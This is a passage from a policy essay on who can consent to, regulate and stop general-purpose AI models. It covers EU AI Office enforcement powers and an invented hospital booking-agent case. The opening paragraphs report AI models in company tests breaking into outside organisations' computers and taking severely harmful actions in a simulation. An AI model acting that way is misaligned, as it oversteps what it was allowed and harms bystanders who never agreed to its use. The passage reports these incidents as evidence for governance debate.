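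The owners of these systems had no say in what happened. They were not users of the models, and nobody could have sent them a leaflet, because nobody knew in advance whom the models would reach. Gradual release would not have protected them either, since the companies were still testing. These cases have limits as evidence. Both companies had reduced or removed the safeguards they put on released products, and Anthropic believes those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. Only six of the 141,000 runs in its first search led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. But the companies run a great many tests, and those six break-ins harmed people outside them.

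Ordinary use of AI agents also affects people who don't use them. If three in ten people let an agent read their email, someone who refuses to use one but writes to ten people picked at random has a 97 per cent chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of writing to at least one person whose agent reads their email. By contrast, a patient who objects to sharing her medical record can at least keep her own file out of the scheme.

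A general-purpose model also has no fixed purpose. Limits on purpose protected data schemes better than most safeguards did, and a dispute over purpose stopped Foresight. A company that sells a model for writing, programming, research and customer service can't draw up a comparable list of permitted uses. A hospital can write such a list for one agent, though the underlying model will still be able to do other things.

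An AI system's abilities and behaviour can change after people agree to its use. Anthropic tested several models in a simulation of the most serious of its four incidents. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models did better, but the difference shows how much can change between versions that a customer might regard as the same product. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and when it later searched the training data, it found no single cause.

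Finally, privacy is only part of what can go wrong with AI, and a rule about who may read a record addresses very little of the rest. OpenAI sorts the dangers into misuse by people, AI that acts against human intentions, and disruption of society, such as rising inequality.

One reply is that data schemes also had bystanders, such as patients' relatives, and that some changed purpose, as Singapore's did. If AI differs from them only in degree on these points, rejecting the comparison would mean discarding most of the evidence on how the public reacts when an institution introduces a system that almost everybody has to live with.

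Critics of the comparison can accept all this and still argue that individual consent cannot be the main protection for AI, because the people at risk are often not the people who sign up. The findings on limits, operators and vetoes may still apply well. OpenAI compares its layered approach to safety with aerospace and nuclear power. In both industries, a regulator has to approve the aircraft or reactor before it operates, and people who live under a flight path have no individual opt-out.

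### Who can stop a general-purpose model?

National authorities stopped ChatGPT in Italy and Meta's training in Brazil. In the European Union a new authority now covers the models themselves. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, through its AI Office. European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists what the office may do:

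- request information, and access to a model in order to evaluate it
- require the company to reduce risks
- fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover
- request it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use these powers when talking is not enough. Under the law's *Article 93*, the European Commission can also request measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

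The office moved quickly at first. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), which went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that providers should get their house in order, and mentioned the power to recall models. The Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents before, according to Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

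OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing the replies, and it had not restricted any model over the incidents.

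It is unclear whether the AI Act's recall power could address these incidents. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Even if that argument succeeds, taking a model off the European market would not stop a test in another country from reaching a European company's computers. Recall suits products that customers are using, but these models caused damage while still in the laboratory.

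The office is also small. According to Pisonero Hernández, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety shortly before its powers took effect, little more than one for each company that received a request in August. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the group Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

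Under this arrangement, national authorities still supervise most other AI systems, as Help Net Security explains. One body in Brussels may therefore give all 27 member states the same answer about a model, while a hospital agent that uses the model goes ahead in one country but not in another.

### Where the four views part

| View | Can people refuse? | Is the purpose fixed? | Who should be able to stop it? | Does acceptance confer legitimacy? |
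|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual release | Yes, by not using it or by opting out | No, people discover uses as they go | The developer, by pausing or rolling back | Largely, if people could easily leave and don't |
| Permission first | Together, before launch | Yes, by the terms of the permission | Parliament or the body that gave approval | Only if people decided in advance and knew what they were deciding |
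| Different operator | Mainly by voting out or replacing the operator | As far as the operator's remit fixes it | A public or independent body | Only if the operator answers to the public |
| Comparison fails | Often not | Not for a general-purpose model | A regulator with power over testing as well as release | No, because users can't accept a risk for other people |

The disagreement about legitimacy is the deepest, because better evidence would not settle it. Defenders of gradual release can point to somebody who uses a chatbot every day and could stop tomorrow. Her choice justifies the service to her, but the Swiss findings suggest that she may also want much stricter rules for it, in which case her use is not an argument against those rules. Her choice also gives no justification to the owner of a company that a model broke into. Beetham's test would count that owner too, because an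 AI agent has power over many people who have never used it.

The other disagreements are partly factual. Someone who thinks people can refuse AI would have to change their mind if agents began to handle most bookings, job applications and complaints. Someone who thinks nobody can stop a model would have to reconsider if the Commission restricted one and the company complied.

### An illustrative case: an agent that books treatment

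Suppose the health service of an EU country with five million patients wants to introduce an AI agent. The agent would read a patient's record, book the scans or operations the doctor has ordered, and rearrange appointments when somebody cancels. The country and all the numbers here are invented.

| View | Before launch | During the rollout | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual release | A trial with volunteers in a few hospitals | Staff confirm each booking at first, and access widens only while errors stay below a published limit | Constant monitoring, an easy way to leave, and a return to the old version if new faults appear |
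| Permission first | A citizens' jury, then a vote in parliament on what the agent may do without a human | An independent body checks each stage against the conditions | New permission for any new task, such as deciding who is most urgent |
| Different operator | The health service runs the agent itself, and outside experts test the model | The supplier of the model sees no records, and the contract lets the service change supplier | Independent reports on errors, and regular competition for the contract |
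| Comparison fails | A study of the effects on patients who refuse, and technical limits that prevent the agent from doing anything but book | Waiting times compared for patients with and without the agent | A new assessment whenever the supplier changes the model, and compensation for anybody harmed |

A small trial can easily miss a rare but dangerous mistake. Suppose the agent makes one, such as cancelling an urgent scan, for one patient in 20,000. A trial with 5,000 patients would have only a 22 per cent chance of including at least one such mistake, and national release would then lead to about 250. The service would need a trial of about 60,000 patients to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one beforehand. Gradual release therefore works only if the early stages are large enough and staff check the bookings closely enough to notice mistakes.

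Patients who keep their records private by refusing the agent can also miss out on cancelled appointments. Suppose that hospitals have 1,000 cancelled appointments a month to fill, and that 60 per cent of patients use the agent. If patients shared the appointments evenly, the 40 per cent without it would get 400. But the agent can claim a free appointment within seconds. If it takes nine in ten before anyone can phone, the patients without it get at most 100. The opt-out rate would not show this, and might be misleadingly low because refusing puts patients at such a disadvantage. The service could prevent the shortfall by holding back 40 per cent of cancelled appointments for people who phone.

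Jurors need to know how many mistakes the agent makes before they decide, and only a trial can measure that, but on the permission-first view a trial on patients needs the public's permission too. The service could ask for permission in two steps, first for a trial with volunteers and a fixed end date, and then for the national rollout once the results are public. This would also satisfy most defenders of gradual release, although it would take longer than they would like.

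Good results alone would not be enough. *From Knowledge to Legitimacy* (Mitra, Sumona and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers on AI for disease surveillance measure how well a system predicts and pay too little attention to whether the institutions around it are ready. An agent could book appointments perfectly from the records and still fail patients whose records are incomplete, who are often the people who have seen doctors least.

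The law would leave gaps as well. The AI Office would supervise the model, and a national authority would supervise the agent. The postponed rules on high-risk AI would not yet apply to a service launched in early 2027, and they would apply later only if its agent counted as high-risk. The service would therefore have to set most of its own conditions.

Whoever holds the power to stop the agent must still be able to use that power years later. After two years the hospitals might have closed their booking offices and moved the staff to other work, so switching off the agent would stop all bookings. The English health service met a similar problem with Palantir. Keeping a smaller booking office open would cost money every year, and a finance director would be tempted to cut it once the agent had worked well for a while. But that office would let patients refuse the agent, staff cope when it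 failed, and a regulator order it switched off.
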